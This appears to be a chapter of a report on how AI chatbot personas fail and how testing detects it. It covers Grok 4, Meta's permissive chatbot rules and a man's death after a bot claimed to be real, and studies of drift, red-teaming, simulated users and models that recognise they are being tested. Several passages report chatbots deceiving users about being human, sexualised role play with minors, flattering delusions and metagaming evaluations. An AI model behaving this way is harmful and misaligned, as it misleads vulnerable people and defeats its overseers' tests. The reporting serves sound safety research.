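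That claim was probably too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had run "dangerous capability evaluations" on Grok 4 but had not released the results. Like OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, these evaluations would not have shown how the assistant behaves in a hostile thread or what it calls itself, even if the results were excellent.

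Microsoft offered Grok 3 to customers of its Azure cloud service in May, in time for its developer conference. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that the company's security teams red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July, found serious problems and planned to give only selected business customers access at first. The account relies on unnamed people and does not describe the problems. If the account is accurate, Microsoft, which had its own reviewers and a reputation to protect, delayed a model that its developer had already released. It would also mean that some of Grok 4's faults were in the model itself, since Azure customers would not be using the X bot.

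Lim's letter contained xAI's clearest later assurance about persona testing. She said the company had added pre-release tests to prevent a repeat and was sharing data about the X bot so the public could examine it. She described the process but did not include the test conversations, scores or pass marks that an outsider would need to judge it.

Outside measurements suggest that Grok's behaviour kept changing without explanation. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compares the web version of Grok 4 with the programming interface, using a prompt designed to test how far a model will endorse ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October 2025 the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0, so the bot was now endorsing the claims almost every time. Scores through the programming interface averaged 24.8 both times.

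The researchers attribute the shift to an undocumented configuration change. Their evidence is circumstantial and concerns one prompt, and xAI could have been running different versions of the model in the two places. On 7 November Musk shared a post citing people inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company issued no official documentation. If a new prompt was responsible, xAI broke its May 2025 promise to let the public review every change. A researcher who tested Grok only through the programming interface, the easiest way to run hundreds of questions, would not have detected the shift.

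## Meta's AI characters and their approved rules

xAI said that Grok's worst posts came from outdated instructions that an update had switched back on. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, staff had stated in writing that chatbots could hold romantic conversations with children, and several departments had approved the document. In this case, the reviewers had apparently seen the behaviour and allowed it.

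Meta's apps have a general assistant, Meta AI, built into the search bar, as well as chat characters with their own names, pictures and back stories. Meta made some of the characters, and users made many more with a tool called AI Studio. The evidence about the rules is strong, because Reuters reviewed the document containing them and Meta confirmed it was genuine. Accounts of why managers wanted looser rules come mostly from unnamed staff, but a lawsuit in New Mexico has since made some internal messages public.

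### What the standards allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters article of August 2025, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. The replies it allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards set only a minimum.

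These rules allowed bots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Bots could also praise a child's looks, and one approved example was an adoring message to an eight-year-old. The rules prohibited bots from describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated the child was sexually desirable.

The standards allowed Meta AI to write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. They also let the bots generate false medical information, but banned definitive medical advice with wording such as "I recommend". They prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people.

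Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage about race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. Meta had long experience with users' posts, but a rule that allows offensive posts does not necessarily suit a chatbot that writes them on request.

### What Meta withdrew

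Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and declined to provide the updated document.

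Someone had written several examples on the subject and drawn a line at the age of 13, which suggests that they had thought about what to permit. A document of that length could still contain a mistake, and a reviewer might have approved it without reading every example. Senator Edward Markey noted in a letter to Meta that the standards repeatedly used children in hypothetical examples, even though the company says it bars them from its platforms.

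Meta had also received earlier warnings. In April, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's bots would engage in sexual role play with users who said they were minors. In May, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Meta about its digital companions (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). After the Reuters article, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version of the standards and said he intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had been in effect. Those versions would be the best evidence of whether the passages were an error, because they could show who added the examples and whether anyone objected.

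Most of the official response concerned children. Attorneys general wrote to AI companies that month in a letter published by their national association, NAAG (2025). They mentioned the rules on false and demeaning content only in a footnote and called them outside the letter's scope.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York. *Stealing Hearts*, a law review article (Browning, 2026), recounts that he had been suffering from cognitive deficits. His wife was alarmed because he no longer knew anyone in the city.

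The woman was "Big sis Billie", a Facebook Messenger chatbot based on a character that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that during romantic conversations, the bot repeatedly assured Wongbandue that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. While hurrying in the dark to catch a train, he fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

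The chat transcript is strong evidence of what the bot told him, but it does not show that the bot was the only cause of his death. He died of a fall, and his condition may have made the journey more dangerous. But he was travelling to meet someone who did not exist, at an address the chatbot had supplied.

Meta allowed its chatbots to claim to be real people, according to Reuters, and declined to explain why or to comment on Wongbandue's death. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", but Wongbandue's mistake was to believe that Billie was a real person. None of the rules that Reuters published required a character to disclose that it was software, including when a user was about to travel to meet it.

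This permission looks stranger beside the rule on false content, which required a disclaimer on a false article about a royal even though most readers would never act on it. A character's claim to be human apparently needed no disclaimer, although it could persuade someone to leave home. Meta may have regarded the claim as part of the fiction, like an actor staying in character, but a theater audience knows it is watching a play. Wongbandue had asked for reassurance because he did not know what he was talking to.

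Meta withdrew the passages about children, but this would not have helped him because he was an adult. The company was still offering romantic role play to adults in April 2025, weeks after his death.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) traces the looser rules to Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023. Competitors there tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot resisted much better than its rivals but was also more boring. According to people familiar with the episode, product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened several limits and exempted romantic role play from its ban on explicit content.

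If that account is right, Meta weakened the safeguards partly because they had done well in red-teaming. It went ahead with the exemption despite staff warnings that it would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and give minors access to bots that would take part in sexual fantasies.

Employees also told the Journal that in autumn 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too slowly on humanlike features. He asked why the bots could not message people first, use their profile data in conversation or make video calls, and why they needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he reportedly said. Staff described the chief executive himself as pressing for looser conversational limits, whereas at OpenAI, managers set a target for daily users a year later.

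Meta's product staff had tried to steer people towards using its chatbots to plan holidays and get help with homework, but the main use remained "companionship", which often had romantic overtones. Restricting romance would therefore have affected the most popular use of a product that Zuckerberg considered a priority.

A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. The Journal reports that he agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teenage accounts from user-created bots, after he had vetoed a narrower limit and more senior executives had joined the lobbying. Meta AI, which could also engage in sexual role play, remained available to everyone aged 13 and over.

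### What the New Mexico records add

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. The case originally had little to do with chatbots, but *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (Axios, 2025) reports that he won access to Meta's chatbot records in November 2025. Meta had argued that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible".

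The state made some of the messages public in January 2026, and Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, quotes several of them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults to use. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that such characters sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

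Public policy staff were among the listed approvers of the standards, but senior people working on policy and safety had opposed parts of Meta's approach. A department's approval does not mean that its specialists agreed, and they may have accepted a decision they could not change.

The records on Zuckerberg's role support both sides to some extent. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Zuckerberg thought bots should not have sexually explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. Stone cited this as proof that Zuckerberg had given responsible instructions. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". In March, another employee wrote that staff had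 "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

The message about parental controls is good evidence that staff asked for them and were refused. It is weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because the employee was repeating the AI group's leaders, who could have overstated his position to end an argument. The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents.

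If Zuckerberg did set the two limits, the product did not follow them. From January 2025, nearly a year later, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations and found that Meta AI would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Adults could also have romantic conversations with characters that described themselves as high-school pupils. A Meta spokesman called the Journal's scenarios "so manufactured" that they were hypothetical. The tests did not measure how often real teenagers had these conversations, but a Meta employee had described similar failures in an internal note. In multiple red-teaming examples, the employee wrote, the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts" even when the tester claimed to be 13.

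After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role play and restricted explicit audio in celebrities' voices. It had promised the celebrities that it would prevent such use of their voices. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version.

The First Judicial District Court held a jury trial from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and a second trial without a jury in May (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico for teen*,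 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

Both decisions were mainly about social media, so neither sum measures harm done by chatbots. Meta also agreed that month to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion in a much larger settlement, which does not resolve any questions about the chatbot rules either. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

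### Why better tests would not have been enough

Testers need a rule to decide whether a reply passes or fails. Suppose a tester at Meta had posed as a 14-year-old, asked a bot whether it liked her, and received a declaration of love. The reply would have passed, because the standards that Meta later withdrew allowed romantic conversations with children. Longer test conversations or more testers would only have confirmed the result.

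| Reply | Under the reported rules | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk with a child | Acceptable | Pass |
| Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Unacceptable | Fail |
| False story about a royal's health, labelled untrue | Acceptable | Pass |
| The same story without a label | Unacceptable | Fail |
| Telling an adult that the character is a real person | Allowed, according to Reuters | Pass |

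The choice of rule also changes the failure rate, so a company could report a large improvement just by relaxing its rules. In a hypothetical test of 100 conversations with supposed children, a bot is romantic in 20, sexually explicit in another 10 and harmless in the rest. If the rules forbid only explicit talk, its failure rate is 10 per cent. If they also forbid romance, the same replies produce a rate of 30 per cent.

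The standards also guided training. If contractors had to treat a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, training was less likely to discourage such replies. The model and the test could then share a fault, as when OpenAI used people's approval both to train and to judge its April 2025 update.

Testing could still catch behaviour that Meta's rules did forbid. The red-teaming with supposed 13-year-olds had found real violations, and managers could have acted on them before the Journal called. Internal tests cited in the New Mexico case also found many failures. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice published by the university where expert witness Damon McCoy works, reports that Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67 per cent of the time. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*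 (2026) refers to an unreleased product. If both describe the same tests, the figure does not measure what the public encountered, and the tests may have helped to keep a bad product off the market.

A tester can also object to behaviour that the rules permit. OpenAI's vibe check allowed for such objections. Meta's safety staff raised them repeatedly without a formal test, but they lacked the authority to change the rules. Parents could not judge the rules. In its guide for them, Meta said that its AI tools were "available to everyone" and came with guidelines on what a model could produce, but it did not mention romantic role play.

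Under Biedscheid's order, Meta no longer decides all of its chatbot rules itself. For five years, the company must prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and must stop adults there from using them to simulate or discuss sexual interactions with a child. A test based on the order would now catch the declaration of love to a 14-year-old, but not Billie's assurance to a 76-year-old man that she was real.

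## Experiments on persona drift and on what tests can detect

Researchers have studied why assistants' personas drift and which tests would detect it, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026 that used simulated users or saved conversations. Hardly any of this work involved live users, so it is better evidence of what models write than of how it affects readers.

### Finding a persona inside a model

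While a language model writes, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. A character trait often corresponds roughly to a direction among these numbers, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the trait shows in the reply. According to Lu and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived such directions from descriptions of traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A developer can use the directions to detect that further training has shifted a model's character, or to counteract the shift during training.

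Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction in a model's activations that represents the Assistant persona. They had the model play 275 roles, such as consultant, oracle and jester. For each role, they wrote five instructions and asked the same 240 questions under each one, producing 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that did not fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself. The "Assistant Axis" is this second average minus the average for all the roles. For example, in a hypothetical model with only two activations, if ordinary answers averaged (6, 2) and role-played answers averaged (1, 2), the axis would be (5, 0), and only the first activation would show how Assistant-like a reply was.

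A direction found this way might correlate with the persona without affecting it, so the researchers also changed the activations while the models were writing. When they pushed Qwen, one of the three models, away from the Assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it stopped calling itself a language model and introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made them give fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character.

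To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, and this happened with three different simulated users. The messages that moved a model furthest included emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature. Practical questions tended to bring the model back.

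The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This weakens the idea that a model keeps drifting regardless of what the user says, since its position depends mostly on the latest message. But the user writes that message in response to the model, so the two can still make each other's replies worse, as Deepa Gupta and Sydney apparently did in 2022.

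Personas far from the Assistant end are not always harmful. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon gives worse advice. In a separate test on harmful requests, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52.

The researchers then limited the movement, using a method they call activation capping. If *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the axis and τ for the lowest position allowed, the software replaces *h* with

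*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis. Suppose that *v* has length 1 and the floor is 2. At position 5 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position −1 the minimum is −3, so the software adds three units of *v* and moves the model back to 2.

Capping cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Without it, the models had complied with 65 to 88 per cent of those prompts, so with it they would still comply with roughly a quarter to a third. The researchers also replayed a few disturbing conversations. In one, a simulated user said his relatives were worried about him, and Qwen without capping replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and nudged him towards healthier behaviour.

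A handful of replays cannot show how reliably capping works, and none of the three models was a frontier model. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in a real product as an open problem. Two other studies suggest that directions of this kind are useful but incomplete. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that pushing a model towards a general critical role, such as a sceptic, achieved 68 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a purpose-built direction in Gemma, and 98 per cent in Qwen. Its test for new errors covered only 16 facts. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure failed to extract directions for some traits, but the researchers recovered one of these directions from a related model with different training. An auditor who finds no direction for cruelty therefore cannot conclude that the model is incapable of cruelty.

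### Drift in newer models

The largest recent comparison is *ContextEcho*, for which Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real programming sessions from people using the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question wouldn't affect the rest of the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length, to subtract the effect of length alone.

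A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully Assistant-like. A model might say it had no preferences after filler but choose Python after a coding session. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. Some current models still drift measurably, and not all newer models drift less.

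These results seem to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that coding kept models in character, but the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked activations during short chats about code, while Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions after long sessions of tool use. A model could stay close to its usual persona while discussing a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

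The measured size of the drift also depends on which model judges it. When Ding and colleagues used five families of judging models across the wider collection of sessions, the average gap was positive with some judges and negative with others. The judges' rankings of which models drifted more were more consistent. A preference for Python is a fault only if the developer intended the assistant not to have one.

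Drift in these sessions was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. A closer look at the start of a session showed that some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. If the same is true of ordinary chat, a limit on conversation length such as Microsoft's would remove only part of the problem. A reminder of about 78 tokens (short pieces of text) restored the intended manner in nearly all the models, but on tests of output format, a reminder that did not mention the persona worked just as well.

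Long conversations can also go wrong without any emotion or change of character. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one mathematics problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. His net gain is 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours, and may then build on that answer.

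Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across 15 models and six kinds of task when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. The same pieces in a single message caused almost no loss, so the wording did not explain the drop. The researchers ran each task ten times, measuring a model's best work by its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16 per cent, while the gap more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but much less consistently, and two turns were enough to produce the effect.

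Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the drop reflects a basic lack of reliability. They attribute it to a misunderstanding of what the user wants, which they could substantially reduce. Under either explanation, an assistant could guess wrong early and build later replies on that guess. It might assume that a frightened man is writing fiction, for example, and keep playing along, though neither team tested this.

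For persona testing, the increase in unreliability matters as much as the lower average. One run of a long conversation is a poor guide to the next, even with the same model and the same facts, so one run that ends calmly doesn't show that other runs will.

### From drift to harm

Llama told a distressed simulated user that leaving the world behind meant leaving its pain. The reply was plainly unacceptable, but experiments with simulated users cannot show what a real person would have done next, such as losing sleep or stopping their medicine. They also cannot show how often people have such conversations, because the researchers chose the subject.

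*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines a selected sample of real conversations in which users had delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. The users endorsed a delusion in 15.3 per cent of their messages and the chatbots in 28.6 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side could influence the other fitted the conversations much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the idea that the two sides amplified each other's delusional statements.

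That evidence comes from messages in conversations that had already become delusional. The sample cannot show how many other people received similar replies and ignored them, and a night without sleep could make a user write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot said. To measure harm, researchers would need to follow people over time, assess their health by something other than their messages, and compare them with similar people who used a different assistant or none. OpenAI's trial with MIT did only some of this.

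### Why a thousand tests can miss a failure

Even a clearly harmful reply is hard to find if it is rare. Suppose that a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations and that testers run *n* conversations like those of real users. Each conversation avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, all *n* avoid it with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, testers who run 1,000 conversations have a 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90 per cent, chance of not seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, they need (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> to be no more than 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of test conversations. This gives *n* = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9999, or about 30,000.

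| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Daily failures in 10 million conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 100 |

By the same formula, if a company runs 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. With 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the company needs twice as many tests to support the same conclusion.

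Testers are much more likely to find a failure if they know what triggers it. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is long, and 1 in 100 long conversations turns hostile, while short ones never do. The failure then occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations overall, so a random sample of 1,000 will probably miss it. A tester who runs only long conversations needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

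### Forecasting a failure nobody has seen

Testers can also learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a dangerous answer. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the chance of a dangerous answer for every test prompt and call it the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the prompt many times or, for a specific dangerous sentence, by calculating the probability the model assigns to those words.

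Most prompts in a large set have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one. The more prompts people send, the more likely they are to send one of those few. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

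In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a forbidden answer 1 time in 1,000, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 100. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. Another tenfold increase takes it to 1.33, which means that the worst of 10,000 prompts would produce the answer about 4.6 per cent of the time. For 100,000 prompts the forecast is about 13 per cent. (The starting figures are invented, and a real forecast uses ten points.)

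Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of settings, the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a company to release the model.

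The method depends on the test prompts resembling those that people will send. It can account for more antisemitic threads on X than the test included, but not for kinds of thread that the test left out. The researchers also checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular assistant may answer many millions of messages a day. Finally, testers must define the failure precisely enough to count it, which is easier for a chemical recipe than for an assistant that encourages slightly too much dependence.

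### Failures that pass one reply at a time

A company can't detect some failures by scoring single replies, no matter how many it scores. *SIM-UT* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, includes a conversation in which the chatbot correctly told a simulated patient to seek emergency care. The chatbot would have passed a test that scored only this first reply, but it withdrew its advice after the patient played down the symptom without giving any new medical information.

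Harm can also build up when no single reply is false. Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that his neighbour is spying on him. He asks a chatbot about it every evening, and the chatbot always picks a true fact that fits his suspicion. If he takes the chatbot for an impartial source, and each fact seems twice as likely if the neighbour is spying as if he isn't, his odds double every time. After ten evenings, they have gone from even to 1,024 to 1. A fact-checker would approve all ten replies, because the fault is in what the chatbot left out.

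*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs in a mathematically ideal way, starts out 50 per cent confident and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became confident of something false. This happened more often with a sycophantic one. A chatbot that invented facts without favouring the user's opinion could also cause false confidence, but sycophancy added to the risk. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, the effect persisted even when the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering. The simulation shows that even a rational person can be misled in this way, but it cannot show how often this happens to real people.

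A longer history can also change how a model replies to the same message. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. When the users expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, rising to 41.1 per cent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A test with only the last few messages would have made the model look safer than it was. The result agrees with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

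An A/B test is run on real users, often over many conversations, but it usually averages their approval. Suppose a new version raises the share of replies that people like from 70 to 72 per cent for 999 users in every 1,000, and the remaining user becomes delusional. Even if he dislikes every reply, the average is still 71.9 per cent and the new version wins. He may like the replies more than anyone else does, because they agree with him, and his ratings then count in the new version's favour. OpenAI's HH won its A/B test partly on users' approval.

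A bigger A/B test does not solve this. A company needs about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A service the size of ChatGPT has that many, but its operator has to count failures separately from thumbs-up ratings. The operator could also follow its heaviest users for months and ask whether they are seeing less of their friends. These measures are slower and noisier than ratings, which helps explain why they are less convenient when a release decision is due the next day.

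### Simulated users

A second model can hold thousands of long conversations with a new assistant before the public does. Microsoft used simulated conversations for Bing, and newer tools give the simulated user more freedom. In Anthropic's Petri, an auditing model conducts the conversations and a judging model grades them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user writes a plan before each message so that it can steer towards a particular moment while still responding to what the assistant just wrote. The tested model never sees the plan.

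Such tests can reveal differences that a list of forbidden requests would miss. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how models respond to users in distress, with and without delusional beliefs. At mild levels of distress, a delusion raised the odds that a model would intervene by 62 per cent on average. But two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost never intervened when the user was delusional, however severe the distress. A developer choosing between these models would want to know this before release, and the test put no real person at risk.

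The length of the conversations limits what simulated users can find.

| Study | Longest conversation with a simulated user |
|---|---:|
| *ImpactBench* | 6 turns |
| *SIM-UT* | 10 turns |
| Lu and colleagues | 15 turns |
| *AI Psychosis* | 34 turns |

The simulated users in *AI Psychosis* (2026) imitate the vocabulary and concerns of real people on the discussion site Reddit. Even 34 turns is short compared with conversations that last for weeks. Longer tests cost more, and the simulated user's small mistakes have more time to lead the conversation in a direction no real person would take it.

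The model that plays the user may also influence the result. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model tended to settle into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When the two models were different, some shifted their partner's style towards their own. Claude Haiku had a strong effect of this kind, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partner's style. When a model plays a troubled user, some of the assistant's drift may therefore come from talking to a model. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using three different models as users, and people inspected the transcripts, but they still wanted a study with human participants to confirm the drift.

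Real users can be harder for a model to handle than simulated ones. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually and rarely went off topic, so they think their figures probably understate how badly models do with people. In a persona test, a simulated user can instead be harder to handle than most real users, because it can press a delusion more relentlessly than they would.

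### Replaying real conversations

A company with millions of users can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing test situations. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the assistant's original reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI calls this "Deployment Simulation" and argues that it avoids a bias in ordinary tests, where people choose situations with a particular failure in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that because the conversations are a representative sample of real use, coverage depends largely on replaying enough of them and having a grader sensitive enough to notice the failures.

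By the earlier calculation, detecting a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 replies takes about 30,000 replays, which a large company can manage. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a type of failure would become more or less common after release 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. That result covers only types whose rate changed by at least half, so it is good evidence that replays can detect large shifts, but weaker evidence that they can detect small shifts or very rare failures.

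Replays would probably have exposed HH's flattery if OpenAI had graded them for it. They would have caught Grok's July 2025 fault only if xAI had run them through the live bot's software.

Independent testers do not have access to a company's private conversations. OpenAI has examined a possible substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared voluntarily. It replayed about 100,000 of them on five of its models and compared the results with its own recent data. People who agree to publish their chats may avoid the most sensitive subjects, and the collection is several years old. A tester who relies on WildChat could therefore miss the private, emotional conversations in which a persona is most likely to drift.

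Moore and colleagues collected chatbot transcripts from people who had been harmed. They replayed 589 excerpts on newer models and had another model grade the replies. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 86.2 per cent of replies, compared with 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Most of that difference has causes other than better models, because GPT-4o's own rate was only 50.3 per cent when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. They had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model was likely to do better on a second attempt. Missing system prompts or stored memories may also have lowered the rate. The fairer comparison, between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent, still shows a large improvement. Progress was uneven elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic or similarly personal behaviour in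 27.0 per cent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The grading model agreed with human judgements 78 per cent of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

Another weakness of a replay is that the user's next message was a response to the old model. Suppose the old assistant told a woman that her dream was a prophecy, and she replied that she had resigned from her job. The new assistant might have told her that it was only a dream, and she might have kept her job. Moore and colleagues discard each new reply and continue from the original transcript, so they test whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes, one reply at a time, but not whether it would have made those mistakes itself. A company also needs tests with a simulated user, who can respond to the new model and so show whether the conversation would have gone wrong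 at all.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with a user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

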